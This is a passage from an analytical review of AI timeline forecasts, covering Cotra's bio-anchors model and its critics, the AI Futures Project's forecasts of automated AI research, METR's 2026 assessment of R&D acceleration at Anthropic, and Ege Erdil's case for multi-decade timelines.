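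Later measurements went the other way. Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of frontier AI training improves threefold a year, so the requirement halves about every 7.6 months. Small differences in a halving time compound into enormous ones:

| The requirement halves every | Basis | Fall over ten years | Year the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | slow end of Cotra's range | 10-fold | 2050 |
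| 24 months | fast end of Cotra's range | 32-fold | 2046 |
| 16 months | Hernandez and Brown | 180-fold | 2042 |
| 8 months | slightly slower than Epoch AI's estimate | 33,000-fold | 2035 |

The last column gives a simplified version of the forecast. It starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and ends at the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. It assumes that prices fall and spending grows at the rates Cotra expected after 2025, without the caps. Changing only the algorithmic rate brings the date forward by 15 years. The ten-year fall would be 59,000-fold at Epoch AI's exact rate.

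Scott Alexander reached the same diagnosis in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review of the model. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had tested Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Davidson had added recursive self-improvement, which moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Crox found that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation but left out the trend towards longer training runs. They expected effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic gains, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. With the corrected figures, Davidson's model gave AGI in 2030.

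Alexander blames most of the error on the choice of task. Later research showed that measured algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the task's difficulty. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already made the obvious improvements, while harder tasks at the frontier still had plenty of room for improvement. That explains the past rate but doesn't guarantee that the computation needed for a transformative model will keep falling threefold a year. Cotra's worry about extrapolating from benchmarks to a system nobody has built also applies to Epoch AI's figure.

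Two earlier critics had come close to identifying the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly attacked the model's reliance on ever cheaper chips, but mentioned in passing that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for price and efficiency trends instead of ranges. Ranges would have made the distribution wider at the early end. Cotra's distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

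A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had determined the answer in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted another input if the estimate of algorithmic progress had been faster. Another commenter replied that Hernandez and Brown's study was about the only usable one at the time, so Cotra had little choice. Even the study's unadjusted figure of 16 months would have given a date well after 2030, as the table shows. But the first commenter also noted that Cotra attributed the 2022 revision mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events, which shows that the model could reasonably have produced earlier dates from the start. Neither point establishes why Cotra made the original choices.

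Alexander's review is less convincing where it treats METR's time horizons as a test of the anchors. He concludes that the short-horizon anchor has failed, since AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and still isn't AGI. But Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback in training, whereas METR's is the length of the tasks it can finish afterwards. Nor has anyone trained a model with as much compute as the short-horizon anchor requires. GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026). If algorithms became three times more efficient each year for five years, that would be equivalent to about 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is close to the lifetime anchor but 10,000 times below the short-horizon one.

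### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in 2021, in an imagined dialogue with earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy. One of those forecasters, the roboticist Hans Moravec, had estimated the brain's computing power in 1988 at 10¹³ operations per second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match it. Those supercomputers arrived slightly early, in 2008, but without human-level AI.

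In Yudkowsky's view, the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. He argues that biology shows how much computation evolution used with its own methods, and that engineers will use computation quite differently. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, he points out, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

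Yudkowsky then tested Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress against the past. If efficiency doubles only every two or three years, researchers with the techniques of 2006 and about fifty times the computing power should have been able to match the AI of 2021. But almost nobody in 2006 could train a network with many layers, so he argued that most of the extra power would have been wasted. He expected more changes over the next thirty years like the one that made such networks trainable. Because developers look for the cheapest method, he thought they would not use the one whose cost Cotra had estimated.

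David Schneider-Joseph later made a similar point, which Alexander shared in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had judged machine learning to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given about the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they provided almost no information about the state of AI in 2020, which the forecast required.

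Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, had recommended the method in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* as the best available way to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. He replied to Yudkowsky that the report sets a loose upper bound on that date, because once a developer can afford one route to transformative AI, someone will take that route or a cheaper one. Cotra had made the same argument in the report and allowed for new paradigms. Karnofsky also doubted that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040, because deep learning had produced most of the field's breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

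If Cotra's route would eventually work, a cheaper method can only bring the date forward, so 2050 is a cautious estimate. Yudkowsky's point about the winning method therefore defeats the bound only if Cotra's route would fail however much computation it used, which he thought likely. The dialogue predicts that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design would probably succeed with decades of refinement. The disagreement about biology was therefore largely about *p*, the probability that Cotra's route would work.

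### What the outcome says about each side

Transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, so no event has contradicted the 2050 median. People call it wrong because newer forecasts are earlier and because one of its inputs was badly off. The corrected model gives a date of 2030, which agrees with many current forecasts, but those forecasters follow the same trends in computing and algorithms, so the agreement is weak evidence that the model or the forecasts are right.

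Events have favoured Cotra's view of the paradigm. Large neural networks kept improving with more computation, well past the level where Yudkowsky expected them to stall. But developers also added a lot of reinforcement learning, so nobody has tested the bare GPT design that Yudkowsky had in mind.

The main dispute now is whether those additions amount to a new paradigm. Since 2024, developers have let models reason at length before answering, a technique called test-time compute. Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it. Alexander considers test-time compute too small a change to be the shift that Yudkowsky predicted. On this view, Yudkowsky was right about the date, but quick success for deep learning now looks like the likelier reason. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* counts test-time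 compute as exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because it altered the relation between training computation and results on which Cotra's model depends. Earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times the training computation of the one before, while GPT-5 used less than ten times that of GPT-4. A commenter on the essay estimated that the technique gave about two years of nearly free progress, and expected the gain to run out as long reasoning came to cost more than hiring people.

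Test-time compute probably broke the simple link between training compute and ability. But most of the gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth comes from faster progress in training algorithms, which happened within deep learning.

The essay's argument about the anchors themselves is stronger. Alexander defends them by noting that the extreme ones roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible anchor hardly changes the date. The essay compares this to an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of aliens bringing technology. Those might cancel too, but a finance minister would still wonder about the rest of the forecast. The cancelling explains why the extreme anchors barely affect the date, but it gives no reason to trust the middle one.

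Yudkowsky had said that nobody could graph the growth of knowledge about AI, and the input that failed in Cotra's forecast was her attempt to do so. Epoch AI has since measured part of that growth, using several years of data on language models that didn't exist in 2020. Forecasters can use the measured rate for the next few years with some confidence if the method stays the same, but not to estimate how much computation a different method would need.

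## The AI Futures Project: a date from automated AI research

In 2022 Cotra moved her forecast to an earlier date, mainly because it seemed that AI would need only enough skill to automate AI research. The AI Futures Project builds its forecast around that idea. Its members first estimate when AI will take over the research, then how soon more capable systems would follow.

The AI Futures Project assumes that language-model agents, trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, will become good enough to do AI research. It doesn't need to assume that these agents could do every other job, or that the system that eventually outperforms top experts will be a language model. In the formula for averaging over paradigms, the *p* that matters most is therefore the one for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Someone who doubts that language models lead directly to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)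 can still expect it soon after the Superhuman AI Researcher, because automated researchers would be looking for a paradigm to replace language models.

### The dates, event by event

In *AI 2027*, a fictional leading company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, each following from the last, then scrapped the result and did it again. They drew on trend extrapolations, war games and expert feedback. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which developers slow down.

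A separate timelines model accompanied the scenario and gave a median of December 2028 for a Superhuman Coder, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat harder to reach. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a personal median of 2030, after adding time for possible mistakes in the model. The group replaced that model with the AI Futures Model in December 2025 and has revised its forecasts several times since.

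| Forecast made | Forecaster | Event | Median, or chance by a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman Coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | late 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | 2030 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 |
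| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | during 2027 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

Lifland's 2030 and Kokotajlo's mid-2028 are different people's forecasts of different events, so they can't be compared directly. The cleanest comparison is between Kokotajlo's own dates for the Automated Coder, which moved about a year and a half earlier between December and April. The group forecasts superintelligence, a further event, separately. The title of the November post says the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "after all", but all its authors consider a different event likely that year.

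Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and found that AI progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By July, newer data had raised that to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Without counting any help from AI, they expected it to take longer than that, because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

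In August the group said its biggest error was its forecast of public attention to AI, because the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. AI's effect on the speed of research was also well behind the scenario, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of that effect at the start of the story. In November new evidence about the effect prompted a large revision.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

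The model tracks effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI becomes more capable and does more of the AI research, which makes the algorithms more efficient and raises effective compute again.

In the model, AI automates coding first. The December version used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. The forecaster chose the time horizon such a system would need, and the model converted it into effective compute using the relation between the two in existing systems. Before an Automated Coder exists, AI takes over a growing share of programming tasks and speeds up the human engineers.

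Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because researchers also need computing power to run their experiments. A lab with a hundred times as many programmers and no more chips couldn't test a hundred times as many ideas. The model therefore combines coding labour with computing power for experiments, and each increase in labour alone brings a smaller gain than the last.

The next factor is "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running and learn the right things from them. Researchers with better taste make more progress with the same chips. In August, Lifland estimated that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times that of a median one. AI reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone when it has both the coding ability and the taste to replace the whole research staff.

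From there, each improvement makes the AI researchers more productive but also uses up one of the easier ideas. If the productivity gain is the stronger effect, progress keeps accelerating, and TED-AI and superintelligence follow quickly. Otherwise progress slows until more chips arrive. In August the group added the time a lab needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. This made the takeoff after automated coding somewhat slower.

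### Extrapolating the time horizon

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the spring revision largely to changes in two inputs. Kokotajlo lowered the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. Both inputs use horizons at 80% reliability, which are much shorter than the more familiar 50% horizons.

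To estimate the effect of these changes, suppose that the 80% horizon was one hour in April 2026 and doubles at a constant rate, and that a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching one year takes 11 doublings, and reaching three years takes about 12.6. The wait would be 69 months with the old inputs and 44 with the new ones, so the date would move from the end of 2031 to the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's actual median was mid-2028, which on these assumptions would require the doublings to get faster along the way.

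Whether they do was the subject of the best-known criticism of the group's work. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which went through the code behind the original forecast. One of the curves in it was "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

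*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*

With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting length. An AI with a one-hour horizon would reach a horizon of one working year in about 34 months, and an AI with a one-minute horizon would reach it in about 42. Under ordinary exponential growth, they would take 55 and 84 months. Titotal objected that a forecast supposedly based on measurements of AI should depend much more on what AI can do today. The curve also fitted past data poorly, and the authors had offered only a short conceptual argument for it.

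That argument has some merit. An AI that can do anything a person can, given enough time, has no limit on the length of task it can complete, so its horizon is infinite. If such an AI is ever built, the curve must bend upwards at some point. Later doublings may also be easier, since someone who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year one. But neither point supports 10% in particular or shows that the bend has already begun, and the choice brings the forecast date forward by years.

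Growth has since risen from about 3.3-fold to 10-fold a year, which *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the shorter doubling time of recent models. This favours the group over anyone who expected the old trend to continue, but a single change from a slow exponential to a faster one would look much the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted data they hadn't been fitted to, using four measures of progress. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to the arrival of reasoning models, but a new training method can produce one jump without making every later doubling faster.

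The measurements are also too imprecise to settle the date. Planned Obsolescence gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or over 14 months of progress at Kokotajlo's rate.

The type of task matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on a random selection of AI companies' internal work than on METR's tasks. Horizons are therefore 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on the internal work, a gap equivalent to nearly two years of progress. An Automated Coder has to do the internal work, so a trend measured on easily checked tasks would give too early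 a date.

### Coding speed as a better guide

In August the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* shifted most of the weight from time horizons to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the excess over 1 and assume it grows exponentially. The switch to uplift makes the shape of the curve less important. It also makes the finishing point easier to define, because the Automated Coder is itself defined by how companies would choose between AI and engineers.

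Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the excess (uplift minus 1), and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The starting value for coding uplift is hard to estimate. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put the average at 4. Using that instead of 2 would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04, a figure from a METR experiment with developers, as roughly a lower bound. Using it would push the date back to spring 2030.

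Both kinds of evidence have known faults. METR (2026) reported, alongside a later survey, that developers in an early-2025 experiment overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. The experiments probably underestimate the speedup. METR (2026) thought so because, by February 2026, many developers were refusing to take part rather than work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and its timings were unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

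Biased surveys can still show a trend. If staff always report three times the true excess over 1, their answers overstate the uplift but still give the right doubling time. At Anthropic, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling more than three times. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate, partly because the newest model in the survey was above Anthropic's long-term trend and partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The argument fails if the exaggeration has also grown, perhaps because staff have become more enthusiastic about coding agents.

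The group added a third method that extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave roughly the same date for the Automated Coder, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because Kokotajlo had chosen most of the parameters by judgement, and the group acknowledged that they might unconsciously have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Three months later, a measurement from inside Anthropic was far outside what they had expected from their model.

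### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay for the work but gave METR free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

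METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. Either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic's models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

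Including unreleased models raises an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with little change in the underlying pace. That explanation no longer works well when the unreleased models are included.

METR also judged that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but stressed that this estimate was uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. Other factors had probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

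Outsiders can't check the case for the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it.

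Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August it reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

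### How "twice as fast" becomes 1.7

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's findings into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. This is consistent with attributing 80% of the doubling in speed to AI on a logarithmic scale, which gives AI a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Attributing 80% of the extra speed to AI instead would give a factor of 1.8, so the choice of method hardly matters.

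The inputs matter far more:

| Pace relative to the past | AI's factor if its share is 80% | AI's factor if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 2 (METR's central estimate) | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.41 | 1.73 |

In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The group estimated that a speedup of 1.7 was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the forecasters had used, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The table also gives a factor of roughly 1.3 for all developers combined, so that reading of the benchmark data would have been little surprise.

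A 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress requires much more than a 1.7-fold increase in researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why in three steps, starting from a doubling of overall progress.

First, effective compute grows through both better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must supply the whole increase. To double the overall growth rate, their rate of improvement must triple if they normally supply half the growth, or rise 2.5-fold if they supply two-thirds. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

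Second, discovering better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra used a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula in which the inputs multiply, and gave the two equal importance:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½

With no extra computing power, tripling the rate requires nine times the labour. The range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes 4 to 9.

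Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes increasing amounts of labour. Cotra roughly estimated that the necessary speedup would be 10 after several months of this. Every researcher would have to do ten days of work each day, which is more than a company could get by hiring ten times as many people. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12.

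The close match between 10 and 12 depends heavily on the exponent on labour. If the exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate would take about 39 times the labour, and if it were 0.7, about 5 times. Cotra acknowledged that substantially more or less than 10 was plausible. The 12 is also self-reported, and METR has repeatedly found self-reports unreliable. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

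Records of code output offer a partial check on the tenfold speedup. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models and found that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026). This is his personal view, and some of his colleagues reject it. The finding supports a large speedup but doesn't come close to confirming a tenfold one.

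### The November forecasts

The AI Futures forecasters used several simple extrapolations to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, then compared them with their full model.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste in a straight line at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
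| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift that each point on the ECI brings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The first two rows leave out further acceleration from AI, so their dates would be too late if the feedback continues. The first row still gives an early date because recent progress has already been much faster than before. In the fourth row, the earlier date assumes there was no meaningful automation a year ago, so the entire speedup is new and growing quickly.

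Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year if there is a "software-only singularity", in which better algorithms keep accelerating progress without more chips. Davidson had moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, so that date applies to one scenario in his forecast, and his overall forecast must be later.

For the last row, the group ran its existing model with many combinations of parameters and discarded every run that didn't show a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI in November 2026. The median date among the remaining runs was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May made the median later, because it ruled out runs in which AI's contribution rose sharply from a lower level.

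Every author settled on 2027 as the likely year for a Superhuman AI Researcher. They differ more about TED-AI, with some medians in 2027 and others later. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, which could matter. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that while METR was still working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly.

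### How much one measurement can carry

Nearly all of the six methods use data from one company, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the revision. If the index overstates Anthropic's progress, or if AI's share is well below 80%, several rows of the table will be wrong together. Extrapolating labour uplift, the method that relies least on the new assessment, gives the latest date. It depends on self-reports, which the forecasters think may be too optimistic.

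The filtered model deserves less weight than the simpler methods because it keeps only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration, which treats an uncertain estimate as fact. A forecaster who trusted the August model would have started with about a 4% chance of such an acceleration. If METR's report were ten times more likely with that acceleration than without it (an invented figure), the chance would rise to about 29%, whereas the filter sets it to 100%. The other 71% would cover cases where METR had overestimated the effect, which make later dates more likely.

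The forecasters might reply that the August model no longer deserves that much trust, but then it is odd to use its simulations to predict what happens next. The surviving runs lie at the edge of what the forecasters had thought possible, and some may match the November figure only because an extreme value for one parameter offsets a mistake elsewhere in the model. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which largely explains why the date is so early.

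Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameter values and faults in the model's structure as reasons it gave such a low probability to what happened. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. If one parameter was set too low, they could correct it and keep the rest of the model. A missing mechanism might also affect the forecast for what happens after coding is automated, and they can't yet tell in which direction.

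Mowshowitz thinks people were surprised because they had ignored evidence that was already public. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and people at the leading companies had been describing rapid acceleration for months. This makes the November figure less of an outlier, though it still relies mostly on Anthropic's account of its own work. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also moved to much earlier dates that month, while the researcher Ege Erdil still expects a far longer wait.

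Research taste is the hardest test of the paradigm. METR's estimate of a doubling covers well-specified tasks, and when its researchers had tried models on work that calls for judgement, they had found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In August Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, pointed to preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste, but those tasks also had checkable answers. If taste on checkable problems carries over to choosing a research direction, the group's sequence can continue with today's methods. Otherwise, AI could automate nearly all the coding while people still decide what to try, and the date for a Superhuman AI Researcher would depend on how long people take to find a way to train that judgement.

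## Ege Erdil: a long timeline without a new paradigm

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI and now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expected today's methods to lead all the way to AGI but put it decades away. Erdil gave a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and a 30% chance that this happens within ten. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil made clear that this meant automating "literally everything" people can do remotely, which is harder than replacing 99% of remote jobs, though neither requires robots.

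None of this depends on language models being a dead end. A related essay for Epoch AI warns against basing forecasts on what AI can do now. It cites a 2013 prediction by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne that computers would take over only work in which a programmer could plan for every contingency. Machine learning soon made that limit irrelevant, and a list of things today's chatbots get wrong could become just as outdated.

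Erdil's date is late because, in the formula for averaging over paradigms, the chance of AGI rises slowly even if the present approach suffices. The timeline would still be long if *p* were 1. His date would therefore change little if language models were shown to have no ceiling, but it could change a great deal with evidence about the speed of progress.

### Skills that evolution refined for longest

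Moravec's paradox is the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that computers do well at things people find hard and badly at things people find easy. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, compares multiplying ten-digit numbers with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at drawing the boxes until the 2010s.

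The explanation is that natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to improve vision and movement, while written arithmetic is a few thousand years old and made little difference to survival. Human brains are therefore close to excellent at seeing but poor at arithmetic, and machines can easily beat them at arithmetic. The argument assumes that evolution kept finding better designs for the older skills. If it had reached the best design early, the extra time would have added nothing. The essay, published by Epoch AI, treats AI's weak performance on some tasks as evidence for this assumption, though not decisive evidence.

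Erdil takes the paradox to mean that AI's advantage over people shrinks as it takes on work closer to what evolution optimised people to do. According to the 2025 essay, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent does.

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* notes that the paradox would be useful if it were true, because anyone could predict which abilities AI will gain next by checking what people find hard. The well-known examples, such as chess and walking, don't establish this rule. They are memorable because people and machines differ on them, but many other tasks are easy for both or hard for both. Researchers would need to count those tasks too before concluding that human difficulty predicts which abilities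 AI will gain.

In a March 2025 conversation for Epoch AI, Erdil admitted that their forecasts from November 2023 had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem. The paradox predicts that AI should master mathematics early, so the result fits the theory, though it shows that Erdil misjudged the speed. It is little evidence about older skills. The paradox applies most clearly to robotics, which the event Erdil is forecasting excludes. How much it delays the automation of remote work depends on how much office jobs rely on older abilities, such as reading a situation or keeping to a goal as circumstances change.

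### The parts of a job that benchmarks leave out

In the April 2025 interview, Erdil predicted that AI would be able to book a flight by the end of that year, but he didn't think this would matter much, because "nobody gets a job where they're paid to book flights." Patel answered that some people do. Erdil's point was that even travel agents spend most of their time on other things, so a system that handles the visible task leaves most of the job undone. Benchmarks tend to measure the visible task because they have to consist of separate tasks with clear answers.

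Patel then argued that everything else people do on a computer is made of steps like booking a flight. Erdil replied that everything people do in the world is likewise made of small, simple body movements, and that the difficulty lies in putting them together. Patel also mentioned an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude played *Pokémon Red* without special training for it. Erdil answered that the model could probably have told a player how to get through Mount Moon, a cave in the game, but had itself been stuck there for 48 hours.

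Such failures may need only a small fix. Patel pointed out that turning a text predictor into a chatbot had taken about 1% more computing power, and that teaching models to reason had also seemed to take little. Tamay Besiroglu, who had just founded Mechanize with Erdil to automate all work, thought these steps looked easy only in hindsight. Adding reasoning would have looked impossible in 2015. It was easy in 2024 because developers already had enormous models, trained on trillions of words, and fast ways of running them. Long-term agency might look just as simple once somebody has it working, but only after years of work on the technology it depends on.

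Besiroglu supported this with a rough count. Over about ten years, training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI had gained a major ability (playing complex games, using language, reasoning) with about every three. Only three or four more orders of magnitude seemed possible before data centres took up a large share of the world's output. If AI still needed to stay coherent over long periods, act independently and fully understand images and sound to do remote work, and each ability required three orders of magnitude, it would need nine in total.

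The count is a weak guide because it depends on how finely one divides abilities, and developers may gain two at once. Models also now finish software tasks that would take a person about a week, so they have gained a good deal of coherence since the interview. They have improved much less on messier work inside AI companies, which is roughly where Erdil expected the difficulty to be.

### Research needs experiments as well as thought

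Short timelines usually depend on AI automating its own research well before it can do other jobs, and then on a software-only singularity. In April 2025 Erdil gave about a 10% chance of such a singularity within a decade. This would be a period of at least a few months in which algorithms improved ten times as fast as before, while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubled.

Erdil gave three reasons for doubt. Research is messy work like any other remote job, so it shouldn't be much easier to automate. It also depends on computing power for experiments and on data from the real world, and more thinking can't replace either. Finally, many ideas that make AI more efficient work only in very large models. Researchers need big experiments to find them and more big computers to benefit from them, so software progress could slow sharply if the supply of chips stopped growing.

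The essay calls these arguments "not very strong" and adds that if they fail, a software-only singularity is about as likely as not. A 10% overall chance therefore implies about a 20% chance that the arguments fail.

How binding the shortage of experiments becomes depends on how well labour can substitute for computing power. The Cobb–Douglas function that Cotra used lets labour substitute without limit, though ever less efficiently. A stricter standard form is

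rate of algorithmic progress ∝ 2 / (1/labour + 1/experiment compute)

where both inputs start at 1. Here the scarcer input sets a ceiling:

| Research labour, with no extra computing power | Progress, Cobb–Douglas with equal weights | Progress, stricter form |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.2 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast |
| 100 times as much | 10 times | just under 2 times |
| 10,000 times as much | 100 times | 2 times |

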